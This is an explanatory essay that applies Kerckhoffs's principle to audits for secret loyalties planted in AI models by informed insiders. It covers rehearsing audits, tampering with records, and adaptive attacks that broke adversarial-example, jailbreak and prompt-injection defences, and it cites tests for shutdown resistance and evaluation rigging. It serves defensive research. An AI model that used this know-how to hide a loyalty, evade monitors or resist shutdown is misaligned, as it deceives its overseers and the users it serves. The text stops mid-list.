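# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Audits for Loyalties Planted in AI Models by Insiders

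## What are Kerckhoffs's principle and an alignment audit?

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, a small, replaceable secret. An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model pursues hidden or undesired objectives. The principle matters for these audits because someone inside an AI company could train a model to secretly serve one person or organisation, and that insider may know, or even have written, the tests the company uses to detect this. An audit that works only against people who don't know about it is therefore weakest against the people best placed to plant such a loyalty.

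### The enemy knows the system

The rule goes back to an article in a French military journal of January 1883, whose author was a Dutch linguist teaching German in Paris. Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, began by separating private correspondence from army traffic. A few people who exchange letters for a while can get by with almost any clever scheme. An army's commanders use one method for years and cannot renegotiate it whenever they like, and the enemy may capture whatever papers they carry. For armies he listed six requirements:

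1. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. The system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without doing harm.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it when they please.
4. The system must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no long list of rules to keep in mind.

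Everyone accepted the last three, he wrote, while the first three were in dispute. The second now bears his name.

By "secrecy" he did not mean the key. He meant the material part of a system: the tables, code dictionaries or machines that people need in order to use it. One of the ciphers he describes shows the split. Take a word, number its letters by alphabetical order, and use the resulting number to rearrange the cipher alphabet. The word Champigny gives 241685379. That procedure is the method, and anyone may know it. Champigny is the key, and tomorrow's key can be Orléans. (This particular cipher is weak: a codebreaker can count letters and guess that the commonest one stands for E. A changeable key does not rescue a method that fails the first requirement.)

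Kerckhoffs objected to secret methods mainly because too many people had to know them. Even without bribed clerks, he argued, if too many people hold a system that must stay secret, any battle in which one of them takes part could compromise it. An army can give the system to fewer people, but then only the commanders-in-chief can write in cipher, which was roughly the French army's situation at the time. For this reason alone he condemned the code dictionary then in service. He also rejected an ingenious new grille, a pierced plate for scrambling letters, because its users would have had to keep it secret, though he thought it looked undecipherable.

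The other half of the argument is that a key is easier to replace than a code dictionary. An army whose dictionary is captured must compile a new one, print it and deliver it to every post that held the old one, whereas correspondents whose key leaks only have to agree on another word. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) extends the point to security systems of any kind, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

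People often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity", which is slightly misleading. The principle allows secrets, but a cipher's security must depend only on keeping the key secret. Governments keep some military ciphers classified, which is compatible with the principle as long as those ciphers would remain secure if published. Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could freely copy. This was partly because officers who had learned codebreaking would make fewer of the mistakes that reveal keys.

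The clause about changing the key matters as much as the one about secrecy, though Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that modern readers often forget it. If a key leaks and stays in use, whoever has it can immediately read everything the correspondents send under it. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but warned that an army would be wrong to count on being able to change them throughout a long campaign.

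Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the rule its mathematical form. It defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$, where the sender picks $T_i$ with probability $p_i$. The index $i$ is the key. The sender turns a message $M$ into a cryptogram $E = T_i M$, and the receiver, who also has $i$, reverses the transformation. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows every transformation and its probability, but not $i$. This assumption is usually shortened to "the enemy knows the system", which is called Shannon's maxim.

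Shannon considered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they are facing, and gave two answers. First, a codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key and assign each type a probability. Shannon did not calculate how much uncertainty this adds, but three equally likely types add $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A randomly scrambled alphabet, with its $26!$ possible arrangements, gives about 88 bits. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe" and in the long run realistic, since the user of any system, even an entirely new one, must expect the enemy to find it out.

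The protection therefore comes from the enemy not knowing which of many possible keys the sender chose. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because an enemy who knows the system can reverse it. Secrecy also decreases as the enemy intercepts more text. With a scrambled alphabet, 15 intercepted letters leave many plausible messages, but 50 usually leave only one. Kerckhoffs had thought a cipher could not be mathematically unbreakable once the enemy had the system. Shannon showed that it could, but only if there are as many possible keys as possible messages, which would make the key too long for an officer to memorize.

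### Secret loyalties and principals

Cryptographers hide a message from an enemy. With a planted loyalty the enemy does the hiding, and the defender has to search.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. Forethought, a research organisation, summarises the work in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which makes explicit that someone must also have caused the loyalty on purpose.

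A secret loyalty must be both undisclosed and intended. If a developer publishes an instruction for its model to favour the developer's own products, the loyalty is overt, and customers, regulators and journalists can at least see it and object. The condition of intention is harder to apply. Kwon and colleagues point to a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If that is right, it was not a secret loyalty, although an auditor who looked only at the model's outputs could have seen much the same thing if it had been intended.

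Secret loyalties differ along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations that switch the loyalty on. It runs from a single trigger, such as a password, to every interaction, with the model weighing each one for a chance to help its principal. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model may do once the loyalty is active, from one fixed output to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. A model that gives one prearranged answer when it sees one password is narrow on both. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives the example of a model that is broad on both, working all the time and without a password to advance some person's interests and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. The worry is that when AI systems do nearly all AI research, a loyal model could tamper with its successors.

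*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reserves the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without any trigger, and classes models that wait for a trigger phrase as basic backdoors. Kwon and colleagues' definition covers both, provided that the triggered behaviour serves somebody.

These two dimensions affect what an auditor can detect. Almost every test misses the trigger if activation is narrow, and there is no particular output to look for if the range of actions is wide. Kwon and colleagues stress that the auditor has one advantage, which is that the loyalty is to a particular actor. An auditor can test a suspicion about a given company or politician by comparing how the model treats that actor with how it treats similar ones.

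The implanter is whoever trains the loyalty into the model, and may be the principal or someone who works for the principal. An informed insider is an implanter who works at the developer, knows its audit methods and may be able to use them.

### What an alignment audit does

The term "alignment audit" is recent. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits it to Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden objective and then judged auditing techniques by how much they helped to diagnose it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden objective in a model and another team tries to find it. *Spilling the Beans* also distinguishes between detecting that a model has a hidden objective and identifying what the objective is. Some techniques can only do the first.

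Developers also audit models that they intend to release. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit of the company's Claude Opus 4 model before its deployment. The audit was a systematic look at the model's tendencies, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates these steps with an automated audit, though the audit looked for behaviour that would weaken human control over a model, not for loyalty. The auditors first chose four behaviours, including resisting shutdown and rigging an evaluation that decides whether the model stays in use. They then tested for these in 16 scenarios. In one, the model learns halfway through a task that its operators will retire it. In another, it comes across a scheduled shutdown that it could disable. A second AI model acted as the auditor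 and ran twenty trials per behaviour on each model under test. An AI judge graded the results from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the model had carried out the misbehaviour in full. A monitor recorded how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. The report notes that the result covers how often a model takes an opportunity to misbehave in an invented scenario, not what the model is capable of.

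A loyalty audit can follow the same steps. It would test for loyalty to suspected principals instead of the four behaviours, use scenarios in which those principals have something at stake, and repeat the runs with a neutral actor in their place for comparison.

All of that is behavioural evidence, which auditors collect with black-box methods, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It is the easiest kind to gather, since anyone who can query the model can get some. Banerjee and Aarne think it is inadequate on its own, because a backdoor can stay dormant throughout the tests.

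White-box methods examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values the model computes while it processes an input). An auditor might check whether the model represents one company differently from its competitors in a way that affects its behavior. A difference alone proves little, because a model will have learned different things about different companies anyway. Banerjee and Aarne expect white-box methods to catch backdoors that black-box tests miss, but they warn that an adversary can design a backdoor to evade the detector.

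An auditor can also examine the training data instead of the model. This involves filtering the data for malicious content, tracing suspicious behaviour back to particular examples, and checking where each item came from. Checking the origin of web text requires a source address and a timestamp, while checking synthetic text requires a record of which model wrote it. Training sets run to trillions of words or word fragments, so even a very accurate filter lets some bad material through. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a filter given full information about the attack still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

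Process records are evidence about people and procedures. They include logs of who changed a dataset, approvals that need more than one signature, saved copies of the model from different points in training, and notes of who authorised a release and after what tests. Some of this evidence can be checked almost mechanically. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and if the hash of the model in use differs from the hash of the approved one, the weights are not the ones that were approved. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare against. Storing every intermediate state would solve that, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the storage to become a bottleneck. Logs also help only if the people under suspicion cannot edit them, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage.

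In practice, auditors combine these. Anthropic has built an investigator agent, an AI system that, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, uses conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools, which read a model's internals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists training monitoring and training-data monitoring as evidence, alongside experience with earlier models.

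### What plays the part of the key?

A cipher's key stays secret even when the enemy knows the whole method, and its owners can easily replace it. An audit has no obvious counterpart to the key. The informed insider knows the black-box tests, white-box tools, data filters and logging rules, and may be able to rehearse by privately running the audit on candidate models before the real one. In machine learning, an adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an opponent who knows it and designs the attack around it. An audit can pass such an evaluation only if something about it stays unknown to the insider while the insider is training the model.

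One candidate is a secret method, withheld from everyone who trains the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a version of this for data filters, advising developers to divide the work between teams so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. Another is a random draw. The developer discloses all the available methods, prompts and samples, then randomly chooses which of them the audit will use once the model is finished. The third is a method that nobody has invented yet. The developer archives the weights, data and logs, and auditors re-examine them after release using whatever techniques exist by then.

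## What does an insider who plants a loyalty know about the audit?

How much the insider knows about the audit depends on who they are and what their job lets them see and run.

### Who the insider could be

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US definition of insider threat in which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. An engineer who unknowingly adds someone else's poisoned dataset would fit that definition, but has no plan for getting past an audit. The informed insider acts knowingly and understands the tests.

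Banerjee and Aarne worry about two kinds of employee. Researchers and engineers work directly with the training pipeline, data and weights, and attract less attention than executives. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A foreign state could place or recruit someone in either position and supply money and expertise from outside. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though an employee recruited by a state belongs to both groups. They base these ratings on motive and access. In the real case of tampering they describe, an outside security researcher planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a model on those repositories.

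*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also ranks company leaders and states highest, and adds that senior people will be among the last whose jobs AI takes over. It predicts that several states will have people inside the leading AI companies by the time AI systems do AI research, but offers no evidence that any do now. It roughly estimates that 25 possible principals deserve priority, or that there are 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider counts.

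### Four degrees of knowledge

Two insiders with the same job title may know very different things about the audit. It helps to separate four degrees:

1. The implanter has read the published literature on auditing.
2. The implanter knows the developer's own audit suite, including its prompts, its list of suspected principals, its data filters and the scores that lead to an investigation.
3. The implanter can run that suite on models of their choosing.
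4. The implanter can alter the audit or its records.

Some of the published literature comes with working software that an implanter can use. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician and then audited them with Petri, an automated auditing agent that anyone can download. An outsider can therefore already test a planted loyalty against a generic audit. An outsider doesn't know the developer's own auditing choices, but an insider may be able to look them up.

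Being able to run an audit's suite matters much more than being able to run a cipher. Anyone can encrypt messages with a published cipher and their own key without learning anything about the key somebody else is using. If an audit has no key, a private run gives the same verdict as the real one.

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns an enemy who knows the system, but some insiders can also alter the audit. If an insider can edit the scores, or replace the model after it has passed, the model with the planted loyalty doesn't have to pass. An attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitoring system too, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. In its January 2026 research note, Forethought suspects that the leading companies cannot yet reliably stop someone from swapping a widely used model for another. Better tests would not fix either weakness. The remedies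 are access rules that bind executives as well as engineers, logs that nobody can rewrite, and checks that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

### Why rehearsal matters

Auditors already look for hidden goals that nobody planted, but the same audits may not work on planted loyalties. An insider who knows the methods can audit a candidate model privately, revise it and keep going until one passes. A model that picks up an unwanted goal in ordinary training may also pass, but by luck, because that training isn't designed to get the goal past the auditors.

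A developer can also select for models that pass the audit. If the developer finds a problem, then retrains the model and repeats the same tests until the result looks good, the final model may merely hide the problem. But the developer would accept a model that passes because retraining removed the unwanted goal, whereas the implanter would discard it and keep only candidates that pass and are still loyal.

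The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt has probability $p$ of passing, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 10\%$ chance of passing the audit, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one pass, and 22 give 90%. A developer who tried the audit once on each of many loyal models would find that it catches 90% of them. But the same audit has only a 35% chance of catching an insider who rehearses up to ten times and submits the first candidate that passes. A stricter audit with $p = 1\%$ raises the number of attempts the insider needs for a 90% chance only about tenfold, to 230.

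The formula treats attempts as independent for convenience, but real attempts would depart from this in several ways. An insider who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. If the chance of passing starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with every attempt, the chance of success over five attempts is 68%, compared with 41% if the chance of passing stays at 10%.

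Attempts can also fail for a shared reason, which makes repeated attempts less useful to the insider. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the insider's general approach defeats the audit every time, and otherwise it never does. Any single attempt still has a 10% chance of passing, but ten attempts are no better than one. Something like this could happen if the auditors examine the training data and every version of the loyalty depends on the same suspicious examples.

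The calculation also assumes that a candidate that passes in private will pass again. If the 10% chance depends only on which prompts the audit draws, and the real audit draws new ones, a candidate that passed in rehearsal still has only a 10% chance. Rehearsal helps the insider to the extent that passing is a stable property of the model.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows $p$ for a real developer's audit. In a January 2026 note, Forethought said only that an attacker who can iterate "perhaps" has a very strong advantage, and listed the experiment that would test this as future work.

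### What holds the insider back

The loyalty has to work after the implanter has hidden it. Lamerton and Roger tested models of three sizes, and each acted on its loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained for comparison, worked nearly every time. In one variant, the loyalty also appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly those from a similar political camp.

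A 30% failure rate may not trouble a principal much. But these models had one narrow behaviour, and the loyalties that worry people most are broader. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, the hard part is getting a model to adopt the principal's interests as a goal it really pursues. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether anyone can build the broader kind with current methods. If such loyalties prove fragile, many candidates that pass a rehearsal will be useless to the implanter.

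An implanter must also rehearse the audit on something close to the final model, which they may not have. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a loyalty planted in month nine of a year-long training run. Three more months of ordinary training could erode the loyalty or change how it shows up, so passing a rehearsal in month nine is weak evidence that the model will pass an audit in month twelve. Planting the loyalty at the very end avoids this, but developers keep updating their models after release, so even that model may not be final.

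The company then has to adopt the altered model. In an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee considers this the main bottleneck. Any researcher can make a private copy of a model loyal, but a company is unlikely to replace its main model with one team's version unless other teams agree. He recommends that several independent teams sign off on each new main model and that the record of approvals be permanent. An executive can pressure those teams, but doing so creates witnesses.

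Compute is probably a weaker limit. Banerjee estimates that training a simple trigger into a model costs about $30 at a commercial fine-tuning price, and supposes that a sophisticated loyalty would cost at least a hundred times as much. At $3,000 an attempt, 22 attempts would cost $66,000, which would be hard to spot in the budget of a leading AI company.

Looking for traces of the insider's work is more promising. Every attempt inside the company needs data, a training job and an audit run. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI monitor reading samples of the training data could pick out planted examples even when they were a small fraction of the data. The insider may also have to ask an AI research agent to do much of the work, which would leave a request in ordinary language in a chat log.

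Suppose that on each attempt there is a probability $q$ that somebody notices, and that the insider continues until a candidate passes or somebody does notice. The insider's chance of succeeding unnoticed is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

With $p = 10\%$, the insider succeeds 83% of the time if $q$ is 2%, 47% if $q$ is 10%, and 19% if $q$ is 30%. The developer can therefore make rehearsal much less useful by monitoring who runs the audit and on what, without improving the audit itself. This works only if the rehearsals happen where the developer can see them. An insider who takes the audit suite and a similar model elsewhere pushes $q$ towards zero, so the developer has good reason to guard the audit's code about as carefully as the weights.

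### How realistic is full knowledge?

Developers should assume that an implanter has read the literature. Anyone who helped build the developer's audit suite also knows what it tests, and good practice will tend to spread that knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated black-box and white-box tests on every saved checkpoint, both during and after training. This would catch some tampering early, but the people who train the model would also see audit results routinely, and an extra run of the suite would look like normal work.

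A developer can divide knowledge of the audit so that no one person has all of it. Forethought suggests keeping some audit details within small groups if rehearsal proves to be a strong advantage. Banerjee and Aarne, discussing data filters, note that people who can't see the whole pipeline work less productively and may build worse filters, while the few who can see it gain power. The concentration of power matters more here, because a senior executive could well be one of those few.

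The likely combinations depend on the insider. An engineer on the training team may know the routine tests and be able to run them, but be unable to change the records. An executive may understand the tests poorly but be able to demand a private run or overrule a bad result. A person working for a state starts with whatever their job provides and gets outside help in using it. Several people acting together could cover all four degrees, although each extra person could also expose the others.

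It seems reasonable to plan for an insider who knows the routine audit and has practiced beating it. Complete control over the audit and its records is much harder to get, and an audit can't be expected to work against an insider who has it.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a well-documented case of a maker who knew the test. Banerjee and Aarne mention the company, together with Theranos and Enron, as a warning about concentrated power without accountability, but the case also shows how a maker can use its knowledge of a test to cheat. Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, on rollers, while a driver followed a published speed schedule. Volkswagen could repeat that test in its own laboratories as often as it liked. Its diesel cars carried software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the test and ran the emission controls in full only during it, so the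 company didn't need to tamper with the regulators' records.

Routine checks of cars already on the road, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's own surveillance tests, found nothing wrong. The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that had seen reports of European diesels passing their tests and then polluting far more in use. It hired a team at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars with portable equipment while people drove them. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides by team member Thiruvengadam (2019). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that the cars followed set routes in California, and that one also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's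 regulator also tested two of the three in its laboratory.

One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Diesels often emit more on the road than in the laboratory, depending on the conditions and the driver, but MarkLines' *VW and Diesel Emission Crisis (Part 1)* notes that the Volkswagen figures were too high for this to explain. The Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company in September 2015.

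All this was cheap but slow. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact about the project to November 2012, almost three years before the accusation, and put the award at about $69,387, roughly a third of what the team had proposed. According to Thiruvengadam's slides, "Serendipity played a major role".

Volkswagen knew one set of test conditions, and the university team measured the same gas under others. The software could have kept the cars clean on the road too, but then cheating would have been pointless. A secretly loyal model is similarly constrained because it has to serve its principal in some situations, but those are harder to find. Anyone could buy a Jetta and drive it, and the law set a limit on its emissions. An outsider usually can't get the weights of a company's model, and a narrow loyalty may appear in only a few conversations that nobody thinks to try.

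Europe was already changing its tests when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed more than 140 hours of driving from 97 road trips by 15 new diesel cars. Nearly all the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was adding on-road measurement to the approval of new models. The European Union made such tests binding for new models from September 2017, at first allowing up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Carmakers know the rules for these drives, but traffic, weather and route vary, so there is no single speed schedule for software to recognise.

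## What happened to adversarial defences once attackers knew how they worked?

Loyalty audits are too new to have a long record of insiders trying to beat them. The closest comparison with a long record is defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. For more than a decade, researchers have published such defences and others have tried to break them. Most of the defences did well in their authors' own tests but badly against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

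### How adversarial examples work

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into categories such as truck and aeroplane, and write $c(x)$ for the category it gives to image $x$. An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x,x')\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(x')\ne c^*(x),$$

where $c^*(x)$ is the correct category, $D$ measures how much the two images differ, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the attacker may introduce. Often $D$ is the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common limit is $\varepsilon = 0.031$, or 8 of 256 brightness levels, which people can't see.

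Attackers usually work from the gradient, which indicates for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would push the classifier towards a mistake. They make a tiny change in that direction and repeat, sometimes thousands of times. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, this kind of attack reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy from about 95% to roughly zero.

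A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right under attack, so it depends on which attack the researchers use. A static evaluation, unlike an adaptive one, uses attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested.

### 2017: ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know the detector exists. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but doesn't have the trained detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained detector as well.

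Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker with zero knowledge, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, which read the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that two simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, which also ignored the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attacker with perfect knowledge defeated it completely. That attacker had to change the images about a third more than before, but the changes were still invisible.

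All ten failed against perfect knowledge. Five added no robustness at all, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The results for attackers with limited knowledge are the most relevant to an audit whose code is secret but whose methods are known. Carlini and Wagner split the training data for one detector equally between the defender and the attacker, who trained its own version of the detector. Images that fooled this version also fooled the real detector 98% of the time, the same rate as for a classifier with no detector. For another detector, the attacker needed only 5% of the data. Keeping the trained detector private gave almost no protection, because the attacker could practise on a similar one.

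One of the detectors had worked in its original tests because of a quirk of the dataset. It flagged images with unusual values in certain statistical components, and it caught adversarial versions of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels of a genuine image are nearly always exactly black, and the existing attacks left faint marks there. This difference between genuine and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the quirk could evade the detector by leaving the border alone.

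Carlini and Wagner also nearly overrated a defence themselves, despite using an adaptive attack. Their first attempt targeted a detector that used randomness, and the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. After working out why the attack had failed, they redesigned it and fooled the detector 98% of the time. This was the only one of the ten detectors they did not consider completely broken, because the attacker had to make several times larger changes to the images, but on CIFAR-10 those changes were still invisible.

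### 2018: obfuscated gradients

Researchers responded by testing new defences against stronger, step-by-step attacks, and some of the defences seemed to survive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients.

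A defence obfuscates gradients when its design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. The step-by-step attack then fails, but the adversarial examples are still there. Fog on a hillside can stop a walker from finding the valley by always heading downhill, but it doesn't remove the valley. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists the three kinds:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which have no usable gradient, or from numerical errors.
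- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model or in how it processes the image, so that each measurement of the gradient is different.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the gradient becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing.

Athalye and colleagues found a general way around each kind, by substituting an approximate gradient, averaging over the randomness or reformulating the problem. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

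The researchers who built these defences had not been obviously careless, and several had tried to attack their own work. One group, which had built a randomised defence, considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, accuracy fell from the claimed 32.8% to zero. Another group had dismissed an attack on its full system because the gradients would vanish, but under attack the system's accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

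Sometimes the original results already contained signs that a defence had been poorly tested. One defence re-encoded each pixel's brightness as a string of ones and zeros. Combined with a special training method, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model. Yet images made to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%. An attack without access should not do better than one with full access unless the full-access attack is malfunctioning. A better attack later reduced accuracy to 30%. The training method alone would have kept it at 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

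Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and said the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to use it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still appear strong because of obfuscated gradients.

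### 2019: advice on how to evaluate a defence

After so many failures, several of the best-known attackers and other researchers wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences properly. It starts with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false. The threat model also determines which attacks refute the claim. If researchers claim only that their defence stops changes below a certain size, a successful attack with a larger change is worth knowing about but doesn't refute them.

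On the attacker's knowledge, they tell researchers to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. They allow a defender to keep a small, easily replaced secret, like a cipher's key, provided that an attacker who can query the system cannot work it out. Random numbers that the defence picks afresh for each input can qualify, even if the attacker knows how it picks them. A fixed set of numbers that the defence adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

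They then ask the designer to switch sides and try as hard as possible to break the defence. They call tests against "zero-knowledge" attackers, who don't know about the defence, "necessary but not sufficient", and consider an evaluation that relies on such tests to be of very limited use. Carlini and Wagner had included a zero-knowledge attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against that. By 2019 they regretted not having explained this, and asked other researchers to stop citing their paper in support of such tests.

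The 2019 paper also recommends that researchers proposing a defence check that the attack has had enough steps to finish, that it always succeeds when the allowed change is very large, and that attackers with more information do at least as well as attackers with less. They should also publish their code. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as they spent evaluating them. But the 2019 paper warns against following its checklist mechanically, since a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences then known did not.

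The guidance deliberately excludes attackers who tamper with the training data, alter the weights or plant a backdoor, because defences against adversarial examples aren't meant to stop them. An implanter does these things. The attackers in this record mostly search for an input that a finished model will get wrong. In a loyalty audit, the implanter has changed the model itself, and the auditors search for the input. The failure rates therefore can't simply be applied to loyalty audits. The lesson about testing carries over more easily, because in both cases someone tests a safeguard against opponents they have chosen and then relies on it against others.

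### 2020: adaptive tests that did not adapt enough

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no authors tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the claimed robustness of all thirteen.

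The table gives accuracy under attack for some of the defences in the 2018 and 2020 studies. Each pair of figures uses the same limits on the attacker. The limits differ between some rows, so the table does not rank the defences.

| Defence | Year of the re-test | Claimed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding pixel brightness, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
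| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| A network component that deliberately breaks the gradient, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several models combined through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Several models trained to make different mistakes | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing the image with random other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

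Most of the accuracy in the last row came from the underlying model, which already had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the mixing. The defence added about one percentage point, compared with a reported gain of about fourteen.

Many teams had tested their defence by reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without asking how theirs was different. Others had stopped testing too soon. Most of these failures were not due to a lack of sophisticated tools. For the models trained to make different mistakes, Tramèr and colleagues began with the original team's own attack code. Tripling the size of each step cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and then switching to a different kind of attack brought it to zero.

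Another defence, a detector, relied on the tendency of adversarial examples to react oddly to random noise. Its designers tried an attack that accounted for the noise and reported that the detector still caught 71% of adversarial examples. But that attack also made the classifier unusually confident in its wrong answer, which the detector could pick up. When Tramèr and colleagues also aimed for an ordinary level of confidence, the detector caught none.

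Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' creators had used, and they needed no new techniques. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated because someone has to understand each defence and find its weaknesses.

These studies are not independent, since Nicholas Carlini co-authored the 2017, 2018 and 2020 studies and the 2019 guidance. The 2020 study also tested only a selection of defences, though Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defence they initially chose. The results are still fairly secure. All three teams released their code, and in 2020 the researchers behind every defence but one accepted that the attacks worked. Those behind the remaining defence did not reply.

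### 2025: defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences for language models. Each was meant to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that the model will read for someone else, such as an email. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

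The figures here are attack success rates, so a low number is good for the defender:

- Three defences changed the prompt. Two of them added instructions or repeated the user's request so that the model would stick to its task. Attack success was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The third used an automatically optimised prompt to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat it up to 98% of the time.
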